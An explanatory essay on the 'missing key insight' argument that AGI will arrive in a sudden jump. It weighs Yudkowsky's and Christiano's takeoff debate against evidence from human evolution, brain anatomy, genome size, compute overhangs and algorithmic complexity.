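# The missing key insight argument for a sudden jump to general AI

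## What does the missing key insight argument claim?

The missing key insight argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work a person can, will arrive suddenly. The reasoning is that general intelligence depends on a very small number of algorithmic ideas, and researchers have not yet found all of them. Until they did, AI systems would stay narrow or shallow, however much money and hardware companies put into them. Once somebody found the last idea and added it to everything that already exists, they would soon have a far more capable system.

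*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that has modest effects to AI that transforms the world. A fast takeoff is sudden, while a slow one takes years, with AI's effects growing along the way. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. An *overhang* is a stock of computing power, data or other parts already available when someone finds a new idea, so they can use it at once. A *key insight* is an algorithmic idea without which nobody could build general intelligence at any realistic cost. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the argument's main critics, calls such an insight the "secret sauce".

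Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. General intelligence depends on very few algorithmic ideas.
2. At least one of those ideas is still undiscovered.
3. Without the missing idea, the other parts are worth little.
4. When somebody finds it, the hardware and the other parts are already waiting.

Therefore the ability of AI systems will jump when somebody finds the missing idea.

### How the premises produce a jump

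The fewer ideas it takes to get from present systems to AGI, the more progress at least one of them must bring. Suppose the distance is V on some scale of ability and n ideas together cover it. At least one idea must then bring V/n or more, which is negligible if there are a thousand ideas but is the whole distance if there is only one. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a catalogue of arguments from AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run future of AI, contains the same reasoning in words: people might find a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps one, and if the technology is also valuable, each step should bring a great deal of progress.

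But even with a short list of ideas, progress could be fairly gradual. Three ideas might each bring a third of the ability, decades apart, leaving plenty of time to adjust. For one big jump to come at the end, the ideas have to depend on one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the argument's best-known defender, makes this point in a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He says a precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the later system's intelligence. The 95% figure assumes that insights add up. If they multiply, and the missing one counts as zero, the precursor has no intelligence despite having the other 19.

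Ideas that depend on each other that strongly would produce a jump even if there were many of them, just as a lock with fifty pins opens all at once when the last pin lifts. So the conclusion has two separate supports, that the ideas are few and that an incomplete set is worthless. Showing that intelligence needs fifty ideas would weaken the argument but not refute it.

The claim that the other necessary parts already exist explains why ability would rise quickly in the months after the discovery. If the new idea needed chips or data that did not exist yet, ability would rise only as fast as people could build factories and collect data, and everyone would see it rising. AI Impacts gives one reason the hardware might already exist. Developers use computation to search for a workable design, train a system of that design, and run the trained system. If the search takes far more computation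 than the training, and the training far more than the running, then whoever completes the search already has enough machines to train many systems and run vast numbers of copies.

AI Impacts doubts that spare hardware could create a jump by itself, because new software normally replaces slightly worse software on the same machines. But spare hardware can enlarge a jump that has another cause. This is enough for the argument, since the missing idea is supposed to cause the jump.

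Yudkowsky sketches how this could happen in his 2021 comments. Somebody combines perception, a library of concepts, and memory for episodes and skills, all of which chimpanzees have. They then add reflection and get something like a human mind. Unlike a human mind, it can grow a hundredfold with a hundred times as many GPUs, the chips that train and run neural networks, and can run some of its thoughts ten thousand times as fast. He lists these components to be concrete, and suspects that a simpler design might be enough.

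### The size of a jump

"Jump" needs a measure, and AI Impacts supplies one. A *discontinuity* is a single advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress would have led people to expect, and its size is the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. If a measure had been rising by r a year and one advance adds Δ, the discontinuity is Δ/r years. Suppose the best chess program's rating had gained 40 points a year and a new program then added 200. That would be a discontinuity of five years. (These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.)

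The real example on AI Impacts' page is also chess. In the records of the SSDF, a Swedish association that rates chess programs, progress followed a trend until 2007, when one advance brought a little over five years of improvement at the earlier rate. That figure depends on how one draws the earlier trend, because a straight line and a curve through the same points can give jumps of different sizes. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment in drawing the trend.

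The five-year jump in chess is modest by the standards of this debate. AI Impacts treats discontinuities of more than about ten years as large, and considers them rare in technology generally. The key insight argument predicts a much larger jump than the one in chess, but its defenders seldom say how many years, which makes the argument harder to test.

The argument is interesting only if its conclusion is about a measure that already had a history. In AI Impacts' example, the number of Xootr scooters in the world went from zero to one on the first day of production, which by this measure is infinitely many years of progress in a day. The first AGI will do the same for the number of AGIs, but that kind of jump isn't interesting. AI Impacts therefore sets such cases aside and looks for breaks in measures that existed beforehand. For example, a machine with some new trait that could revolutionize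 the economy should show up in the ability to turn resources into profit, which people measured long before AI existed.

### Two arguments that resemble it

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI systems will improve AI systems, which will then be better at making further improvements, and so on. AI Impacts lists it separately, under "Intelligence explosion", and notes that it would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would go only a little faster than the last. The process could run on thousands of small improvements, without any key insight. Conversely, finding the missing insight could cause a sudden jump to a machine of human ability, even if that machine were no better at AI research than the people who built it.

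The key insight argument has long been mixed with the idea of self-improvement. In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good, in a passage that Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes, guessed that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the intelligence of a baby would then be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. People could then educate the baby Newton, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Everything up to the baby Newton is close to the key insight argument, with one hard conceptual step followed by spending. Self-improvement begins only with the request for a new design. In Yudkowsky's sketch, too, the missing piece has its effect before the enlarged mind goes on to build a smarter one.

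Growth can also be very fast with no break in trend. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimates about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Someone with the right growth curve could predict the progress in each of those years. According to the key insight argument, no such curve exists, or at least past data would not reveal it.

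Christiano calls a takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The name is misleading, because an economy that doubles in four years is growing several times faster than the world economy does now. Yudkowsky expects no such four-year period. He thinks world output will stay roughly on its old trend until a sufficiently capable AI abruptly ends that trend.

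The dispute matters because, as AI Impacts points out, a large discontinuity would make a single deployment unusually important and make it easier for one party to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that nobody else could contest. Without such a jump, people can expect to face weaker versions of the same dangers first, and plans that assume one decisive moment become much less useful.

### From McCarthy to the texts of 2018

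Part of the argument is much older than the takeoff debate. John McCarthy, who coined the name "artificial intelligence", said for decades that the obstacle was conceptual. In his interview notes *AI: The Second Wave* (1987), he wrote that there were conceptual problems nobody had formulated, and put human-level AI between 5 and 500 years away. He repeated that range in slides for a 2004 talk. McCarthy (2004) also says that computers a thousand times faster, more entries in Cyc (a large hand-built store of common-sense facts) and bigger neural networks would not be enough, and that the field most likely needs fundamental new ideas.

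McCarthy also believed in a hardware overhang. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that most AI researchers thought human-level AI required new fundamental ideas. His own opinion was that the computers of thirty years earlier, around 1977, had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them.

McCarthy, though, spoke of missing ideas in the plural. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, reports his 1978 joke that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects. McCarthy's *From Here to Human-Level AI* lists many unsolved problems, from representing common-sense knowledge to giving programs some view of their own mental states. He did suspect that a generally intelligent logical program would be compact, probably needing only its reasoning mechanisms, including one for conclusions that later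 information can overturn, and a way of moving between contexts. In an undated clip, *AI will be simple*, he imagines that AI takes 200 years to achieve and that somebody then writes the textbook. He says the hardest part to write will be the explanation of why nobody thought of it 200 years before. He also recalls how slowly logic developed, with 150 years between Leibniz's invention of binary numbers and Boole's propositional calculus.

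McCarthy also disagrees with the argument on two points. He did not think an incomplete set of ideas was worth little, since he was willing to call programs "somewhat intelligent" when they performed impressively with the few mechanisms people already understood. He also concluded from the need for new ideas that nobody could say when human-level AI would come, and did not predict a jump.

The idea of a sudden jump became the centre of attention in 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky argued that a mind's general design matters more than how many particular things it knows, so a small team with the right design could get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought the accumulated particulars mattered more. Much of Yudkowsky's case relied on self-improvement, so the debate is not a pure statement of the key insight argument. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff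 Speeds*, a later account of the dispute, describes Christiano as taking over the defence of gradual progress from Hanson in 2018.

Two texts published on 24 February 2018 named the argument in order to dispute it. Grace (2018), *Will AI see sudden progress?*, announced AI Impacts' collection of reasons to expect discontinuous progress near AGI. Grace explained that much of the evidence seemed to be in personal conversations, and that years of argument had changed few minds. She noted that Christiano had had basically the same idea at the same time. Christiano (2018), *Takeoff speeds*, went through the arguments for a fast takeoff one by one, including "Finding the secret sauce". Elsewhere in the essay, he asks whether universality, the ability to keep learning by itself to any level, requires some ingredient that no amount of effort could replace. He thinks this is unlikely, mainly because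 technology has seldom worked that way.

The tidiest versions of the argument come from people who did not believe it. Grace found none of the arguments on her list very compelling, but she concluded that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave sudden takeoff a substantial probability.

AI Impacts presents its version under the heading "One algorithm". If intelligence is simple and nobody has found the algorithm yet, its discovery should bring a discontinuity. If researchers already have the algorithm and still lack AGI, what remains is mostly to accumulate enough hardware to run it. That would ordinarily suggest continuous progress, though some people argue for a jump in this case too. AI Impacts suggests that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may already be the algorithm. People who agree that general intelligence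 has a simple core can therefore disagree about whether to expect a jump, because they disagree about whether that core has been found.

AI Impacts rated the argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare. It would change its view if it found both that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities, which earlier searches had missed, and that there is strong reason to think intelligence is particularly simple for an invention.

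## Why might general intelligence have a single simple core?

The best evidence that general intelligence depends on few ideas is human evolution, the one case where it has certainly appeared. The human and chimpanzee lineages split six or seven million years ago, or roughly 250,000 generations, and natural selection can spread only a limited number of new gene variants in that time. Yet those changes were enough for humans to build nuclear power plants, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites.

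Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what this shows. Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can't have prepared the brain separately for each subject a nuclear plant requires, such as physics, chemistry and metallurgy, because none of our ancestors practised them. It prepared hominids (the human line and its relatives) for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting each other, and the same brain turned out to be able to do the rest. Selection had added only a modest number of genes to an animal already well adapted to life as an ape. He concludes that some small change to an ape's brain must bring a great many new subjects within reach at once.

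In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky concludes that most of the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence is almost certainly algorithmic, even though human brains are about four times as large. He notes that organs can change size quickly under strong selection. If enlarging the brain of Australopithecus, an early hominid, had been enough to make a human, he thinks evolution would have done it much sooner.

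That inference is weaker than it looks, because brain tissue needs a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy may stop other apes from growing more neurons. Brains might therefore have grown slowly because food was limited, regardless of how their algorithms were changing.

Yudkowsky's other inference from brain size is better. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less tissue, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would shrink the brain to save energy. Hominid brains grew instead, so improvements in design must have made additional tissue more valuable. On this account, better algorithms and more hardware each made the other more valuable.

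### Was evolution selecting for intelligence?

Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the things humans are good at. A chimpanzee's survival doesn't depend on doing science or passing on technology. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at both, but natural selection didn't favor those changes. Selection doesn't favor a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups.

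This argument rests on a general claim that progress tends to be smooth on the measure somebody is optimising and can be abrupt on any other. If breeders select dogs for coat colour for a century and then switch to speed, speed will rise quickly because the breeders changed their goal, not because of anything particular to speed. AI developers care about usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise smoothly. AI Impacts infers that if something had selected for human-like success from the start, there would probably have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that resembled humans but were somewhat less capable.

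Yudkowsky agrees that evolution wasn't selecting for generality, and that the curve should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it. But he says that evolution still found a small change to minds that had enormous effects, so designs with that property are possible, whatever it was selecting for. He also complains that Christiano gives reasons to discount the one known case and then assumes smoothness by default, without ever deriving a smooth curve for AI from anything known about minds.

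The same disagreement appears in *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, which describes possible minds as points on a landscape where height is intelligence. The argument is that evolution takes small steps, so if it gains a lot of height quickly, there must be a cliff nearby, whatever it was selecting for. A commenter replies that evolution may have wandered more or less at random until selection for intelligence began. The climb afterwards could have been continuous, and fast only by evolutionary standards.

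I think Yudkowsky and Christiano each show something, but less than they would like. Yudkowsky shows that a small change can bring wide generality to an ape that already had vision, memory, motor control and a good deal of social reasoning, which took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The first premise of the key insight argument is about the whole path to general intelligence, so a small last step isn't enough to establish it. Christiano shows that there might be a more gradual path, but not that AI developers will take it.

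Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, points out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that developers also optimise stand-ins for what they want. They may train systems on whatever is easy to measure and hope that the skills generalise, as happened with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. Their systems' other abilities could then jump for the same reason that hominids' did. Christiano accepts that this happens within individual training runs, but says it doesn't happen across the field as a whole.

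### The cultural explanation

Perhaps a single human isn't much cleverer than a chimpanzee. Hanson argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the key human advantage was the ability to accumulate knowledge through culture. Language made knowledge precise and portable, and free hands and a wide range gave people more uses for it. He adds that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, after which it grows rapidly. He therefore thinks no great advance in brain design was needed.

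The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Some of his best evidence concerns European explorers stranded in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had ordinary human brains and often months to work things out, but many starved because they lacked the local people's accumulated knowledge of which plants to eat and how to prepare them.

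Comparisons of young children with apes provide similar evidence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to two-and-a-half-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on social problems, especially learning a solution by watching someone else. Children that age are still developing, so the result is only weak evidence of how adults compare.

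Ngo offers one explanation for why culture would have a threshold, drawing on experiments by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for about 1/(1 − p) steps on average. That is 10 steps at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in copying can therefore determine whether skills die out or last long enough for somebody to improve them.

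If culture caused the jump in human abilities, that jump is weaker evidence for a similar one in AI, because language models learn from humanity's written knowledge from the start. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the abilities of ancestral humans rose smoothly as their brains grew, and that culture caused the sudden acceleration. He finds it implausible that AI research has a comparable overhang, a hidden factor of about a billion.

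Yudkowsky had considered much of this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He says that if writing gets credit for nuclear weapons, that same credit cannot also go to larger brains. But the two causes depend on each other. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, he thinks they would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also considers whether passing on knowledge is a one-time gain, with most of the benefit arriving when a species goes from retaining nothing to retaining 1%. He asks why, if so, the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech, and leaves the question open.

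Ngo asks whether a simple change would have made apes much better at accumulating culture, and gives even odds. He considers three explanations of why no other species has anything like human culture:

- Advanced cultural skills aren't much use to a species without near-human abilities in other areas (40%).
- They would be useful, but selection doesn't favour them directly (45%).
- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15%).

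The percentages are his rough estimates of how likely each is to be the main explanation. Only the second helps Christiano's case much. It has a plausible mechanism, since language is useless without a listener and speakers can lie. Ngo has doubts because altruism faces similar obstacles and evolved anyway, perhaps by starting among relatives.

One reply is that it must have one, because humans exist. A fairly small set of changes turned an ape into a culture-bearing animal, so the question is whether AI developers would overlook a comparable change. Another reply is that evolution didn't overlook the change, since a monkey that is slightly better at imitation may not have more surviving offspring than its neighbours, which would leave selection nothing to act on. Breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation could help show whether it would come as suddenly as it did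 for humans, but the experiment would take a few hundred thousand years.

### Counting neurons

If the human brain contained some new component, anatomists might hope to find it. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed the isotropic fractionator to count a brain's neurons. They dissolve brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, count the nuclei in small samples and use an antibody to identify those from neurons. Azevedo (2009) and a team in Brazil applied the method to human brains and concluded that humans are just large primates in cellular composition.

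The human brain is now usually estimated to have 86 billion neurons. The central claim of *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (Herculano-Houzel, 2012) is that this is about what a primate brain of that size should have. Humans differ from other great apes in the total number of neurons, especially in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Herculano-Houzel gives 16 billion cortical neurons for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), which she directed, reports that the prefrontal region, often credited with human planning, has no more than its expected share.

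These are rough averages. In three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares, the mean number of human cortical neurons was about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. Within each study, individuals differed by 100% or more.

Elephants show why the location of neurons matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human number. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

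According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution*, the human brain reached its size mainly by continuing to grow at the foetal rate into early infancy, after changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes the bolder hypothesis that extra copies of one short stretch of protein drove much of the expansion of the brain in monkeys, apes and humans. If either is right, a small genetic change can produce a much larger brain, though it would not follow that the larger brain was enough to produce human intelligence.

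Cell counts can't settle that, because two brains with equal numbers of neurons can be wired very differently. In *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution*, the anthropologist Ralph Holloway holds that reorganisation mattered at least as much as size. The article's example is a large spindle-shaped neuron that, among primates, is found only in apes and humans and is much more common in humans. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* describes many causes, from metabolism to behaviour, that reinforced one another over generations. If so, it would be a mistake to look for a single decisive change.

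### How much design fits in a genome?

The genome limits how complicated the brain's inborn design can be. It has about 3.1 billion letters, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters. That makes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of this probably does nothing important. A common estimate is that selection preserves about 8% of it, which would be 62 megabytes, and that includes the instructions for the rest of the body, such as the liver and the immune system.

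If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons has 1,000 connections, a low figure, the brain has 86 trillion connections. Recording where each one goes takes about 36 bits, so the full list would fill nearly 400,000 gigabytes, half a million times the capacity of the genome. Since the genome can't contain a wiring diagram, it has to contain rules for growing a brain, and experience determines much of what those rules leave open.

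The same arithmetic works for the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. Geneticists count about 35 million single-letter differences, about half of which arose on the human side. If 8% of that half fall in the working part of the genome, there are 1.4 million changes to record. Each takes 30 bits for its position and new letter, so together they take up about 5 megabytes. This rough figure leaves out inserted and duplicated stretches, but it also counts too much, because the working part changes more slowly than the rest and most of the changes have nothing to do with thinking.

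Five megabytes is about the size of a phone photo, so the figure is strong evidence against the view that human intelligence requires an enormous inborn program. It is weak evidence for a single idea, because five megabytes has room for a thousand separate mechanisms of 5 kilobytes each.

### One circuit, many uses

The cortex offers more direct evidence for a common method. Its areas do very different jobs but look much alike under a microscope, with similar cell types arranged in layers. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex, performs the same basic operation. On this view, a visual area handles sight because its input comes from the eyes, and one learning procedure would handle vision, hearing, movement and language. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses this idea to argue that a new kind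 of AI could advance very suddenly.

Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested part of it by redirecting visual signals to the auditory cortex in ferrets, which are born so immature that the fibres from their eyes are still growing towards their targets. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed the normal targets of those fibres on one side of the brain and cut the connection from the ears to the auditory thalamus, the relay station that supplies the auditory cortex. The fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex, which the researchers had not operated on, received signals from the eyes.

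In 1988 the team first reported cells in the auditory cortex that responded to light, some with preferences typical of visual cells. Two years later they described a two-dimensional map of the visual field there, whereas normal auditory cortex maps only one dimension, pitch. In 2000 they found that cells preferring lines at the same angle formed clusters, as they do in visual cortex. The clusters were less orderly than in normal visual cortex, and the long-range connections only partly resembled those of a visual area.

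Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether ferrets could see with the rewired pathway. They rewired one hemisphere of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to respond one way to a sound and another way to a light. They showed the light only to the normal hemisphere during training, then showed it in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to light. They could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

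These results show that a cortical area's input strongly influences what the area becomes. But the experiment swapped one sense for another in newborns, so it doesn't show that the same circuit could learn to plan or speak. The untidy maps also suggest that some properties of auditory cortex don't depend on its input.

There is also anatomical evidence against uniformity. A well-known count from 1980 found nearly the same number of neurons under a given area of cortical surface in species from mouse to human, apart from the visual cortex of primates. When Herculano-Houzel and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2008, mostly in primates, the number varied threefold between species. Within one brain, the layer that receives most incoming signals is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. The cortex also holds only about a fifth of the brain's neurons and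 depends on other structures for memory, motivation and the choice of actions.

Even a perfectly uniform cortex would fit awkwardly with the argument from chimpanzees. Mice and ferrets also have a neocortex, so if its common circuit is the core of general intelligence, that core is very old and chimpanzees have it too. Something else must then separate humans from chimpanzees, such as more neurons, better copying or an additional mechanism. Someone who uses both arguments has to explain whether the simple core is the circuit all mammals share or the small change only humans have.

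### Do correlated abilities reveal a common core?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a single number, called the general factor or g. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky offered this pattern as one reason to expect undiscovered insights about the design of minds.

But g describes differences between people, and people all have roughly the same brain design. Hanson says there is little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack. He suggests more ordinary causes, such as clever people tending to have children together, or a chemical resource that affects the whole brain.

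In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlation can arise without a shared cause, from many independent abilities, provided that each test uses a lot of them. Suppose two tests draw at random on a large pool of equally important abilities, one using a fraction a of the pool and the other a fraction b. Because some abilities will affect both tests, the expected correlation between the scores is √(ab). If each test uses half the pool, the expected correlation is 0.5.

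Comparisons between species are closer to what the argument needs, because different species do have different brains. Peñaherrera-Aguirre (2023) uses a general factor of ability across primate species and estimates it for extinct ones from skull volume. The estimates assume that brain volume and ability were linked in extinct primates as they are in living ones, so they can't show independently that intelligence grew with brain size. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, an essay comparing brains with neural networks, describes intelligence as rising slowly with the number of neurons, with primates getting more from each neuron than most other animals. That looks like an old improvement in design followed by a long period of growth.

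### Simple, easy to find, and single

Much of this evidence is about simplicity, and people easily draw conclusions about discovery from it. A short idea is quick to copy once somebody has it, but its shortness does little to help anyone find it. Natural selection can be explained in a couple of sentences, yet nobody worked it out properly until the nineteenth century. A program of 1,000 bits is shorter than this paragraph, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, far too many to try.

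One reason AI Impacts mentions for suspecting that intelligence is simple is that evolution found it relatively quickly. But speed is evidence about how hard something is to find from a particular starting point. The evidence is also biased, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, because observers exist only where intelligence evolved. They will always find that it evolved in their own past, however unlikely that was.

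A simple core could still contain many ideas. The cortical circuit could be small enough to describe in a few pages and still combine a dozen separate inventions, which evolution could have added one at a time, each with some benefit of its own. Biology gives fairly good reason to think the inborn design is compact, but much less reason to think it would be useless with one piece missing.

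## Would finding the last ingredient cause a jump?

Even if general intelligence depends on a key insight that nobody has found yet, AI systems might still improve gradually, either because they do fairly well without it or because the first systems to use it are weak and expensive. A jump happens only if the old systems are poor and the new one is strong almost from the start. How poor the old systems are depends on how the parts of a mind combine, and how strong the new one is depends largely on whether companies already have the computing power to make full use of the insight.

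### When parts multiply

In a hypothetical example, an AI system has 20 parts, such as perception, memory and planning, each with a quality score between 0 and 1. Nineteen score 1 and the last scores 0.05. If ability is the sum of the scores, the system has 19.05 points out of 20, and perfecting the last part adds about 5%. If ability is the product, the system has only 0.05 out of 1, and perfecting the last part makes it twenty times as able.

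If a system's ability is the product of its parts' qualities, replacing a part of quality q with a perfect one multiplies ability by 1/q, however many parts there are. So the size of the jump depends on how good a workaround developers had before the discovery. If their workaround scored 0.5, the discovery would only double the system's ability.

Even a very bad substitute doesn't guarantee a jump. Suppose researchers improve the weak part by 35% a year. It then takes ten years to get from 0.05 to 1, and the system's ability also rises by 35% each year. The total gain is still twentyfold, but people could have extrapolated it after three or four years. A jump requires the last part to work almost fully from the start. New ideas often work badly at first, though the word "insight" suggests otherwise. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page on the dispute, mentions the possibility that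 researchers discover something big and then need years of tinkering to get it to work well.

The multiplying model fits a real mind better on some measures than on others. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, after which he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. His IQ score stayed above average, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Useful work is probably more like running one's own life than like taking a test, which favours the multiplying model. But other people could make up for some of what Molaison had lost, and developers can look for ways around a missing part.

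### Spare compute

Suppose companies already train their largest systems with 10²⁶ operations, and somebody finds a method that needs only 10²⁴ to reach human-level work. The first full-scale run with that method would use a hundred times as much compute as human-level work requires. If the method keeps improving with scale, the resulting system would be well beyond human level, even without any new data centres.

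Suppose the first crude form of the same method needs 10²⁸ operations, a hundred times more than anyone can run. With the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, companies would need a little over three years to reach that size. If researchers also made the method three times as efficient every year, it would take a little under two years. During that time, people could train smaller versions, see that they were improving, and prepare for the full-sized one. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that a real key insight can bring either a jump or a slow, expensive arrival, depending on how much computation its first working form needs.

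The factor of 100 measures only how far the first run overshoots human level. The size of the discontinuity also depends on how well the old method worked. Open Philanthropy uses effective compute, which combines compute with the quality of the algorithms. If the old method would have needed 10³² operations for human-level work, a method that needs 10²⁴ multiplies effective compute by 10⁸. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, the discovery would bring eight years of progress at once. That is a little less than the ten years that AI Impacts treats as large.

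A company would probably try the method with 10²⁰ or 10²² operations before a full-scale run, to see whether it worked and whether it improved with size. Those small systems would be below human level, so a weaker version would still come first. But the full-scale version could follow within months or even weeks, since the company would already own the machines for the next size up.

Spare compute also needs an explanation. AI Impacts points out that developers should use more hardware early if it brings large gains cheaply. It would be surprising if they left those gains unused until the end, unless the opportunity appeared suddenly, as it could with a new algorithm.

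*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates an overhang with a company that keeps improving its products but has no sales department. When the chief executive finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The essay uses this example to explain Christiano's view of evolution, and to suggest that AI companies, which care about profit, wouldn't make such an obvious mistake. That reasoning applies to improvements that companies neglect, but the key insight argument is about an improvement that everybody wants and nobody knows how to make. A company could lack that kind of improvement however much it cared about profit.

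Money can also create an overhang. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky says that a slightly worse AI may well exist first without producing a result exciting enough to persuade a board to spend $100 million on scaling it up. A company might then find the idea at small scale and give it a hundred times more compute in one decision. Christiano replies that this is much easier when few people have been spending money on something, and he expects AI companies to be investing enormous sums by the time AGI is close. A board that could approve a hundredfold increase for a project that costs $1 million couldn't do the same for one that costs $10 billion.

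### A change of complexity class

A commenter in the 2018 discussion of *Takeoff speeds* suggested that one insight could be worth far more than a hundredfold saving if researchers are solving some crucial part of the problem with an algorithm in the wrong complexity class. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. For example, the straightforward way to split a signal of n samples into its frequencies takes about n² steps, while the fast Fourier transform takes about n log₂ n. With 1,000 samples, the fast Fourier transform needs about ten thousand steps instead of a million, a saving of about 100 times. With a million samples, the saving is about 50,000 times.

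An insight of this kind saves the most computation on problems that were too big for the old method. The commenter thought it could cause an especially fast takeoff if enough hardware already existed when somebody found it. Without the hardware, the insight would have little effect. For example, Gauss worked out a fast Fourier transform in about 1805, but it became important only after people had computers to run it on.

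Most improvements in complexity are smaller. Strassen's method for multiplying matrices reduces the number of steps from about n³ to about n^2.81. For n = 1,000, that saves less than a factor of four, even ignoring its extra overhead. The commenter left Strassen's method out because they were looking for savings of a factor of around 100 on problems of the size people were already solving.

Christiano replied that he knew of no example with a significant economic impact, and that his view would change a lot if such cases were common. The commenter offered some tentative ones, including the fast Fourier transform and public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. But the commenter agreed that such gains are rare on problems many people care about. Once an algorithm is close to the best possible one, no large gains remain. Large gains seem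 more common on obscure problems, which can stay obscure because nobody has a fast way to solve them. Intelligence as a whole has had plenty of attention, but the subproblem holding back progress might not have.

### Has AI depended on such insights?

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano responds briefly to the "secret sauce" argument. He says that this pattern hasn't been common historically, and that he sees no reason to expect AGI to be different, apart from the other arguments for a fast takeoff. He also thinks the closest comparison is past AI applications, which have depended relatively little on key insights. He asks people who disagree to name the examples they find most convincing.

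Yudkowsky's examples of jumps include the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the Wright brothers, and two programs from the AI company DeepMind: AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He describes AlphaFold 2 as many separate secret sauces that only DeepMind knew how to combine. That fits the view that the parts multiply each other's effects, but it is a poor example of a single missing idea.

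In another part of his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano says he expects such ideas to be rare because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work. The more people have searched an area, the more confident he is that doing much better will take a lot more work. He considers this an extremely strong regularity in large industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. But it is weaker evidence that such ideas are rare if everybody searches in the same place. A thousand researchers improving one kind of system may overlook an idea that belongs to another kind, so they have searched less thoroughly than their number suggests.

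### A weak general system first?

Christiano's reply about "universality thresholds" concerns AI that can keep learning by itself to any level of ability. He argues that developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so if universality is very valuable, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. They don't start with a nearly complete person, though he says it's easy to picture a weak AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks. An AI like that would become universal only when it was already close to human in other respects, and would then take off.

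Suppose a universal system costs a hundred times as much to run as a specialised one. Customers would still pay for it to do jobs that no specialised system could do, if those jobs were worth more than the cost. The first universal systems would therefore be slow and clumsy, and people would have time to see them improve. Christiano suspects that researchers could already have built universal AI in 2018, but that it would have been very slow and wasn't important for performance.

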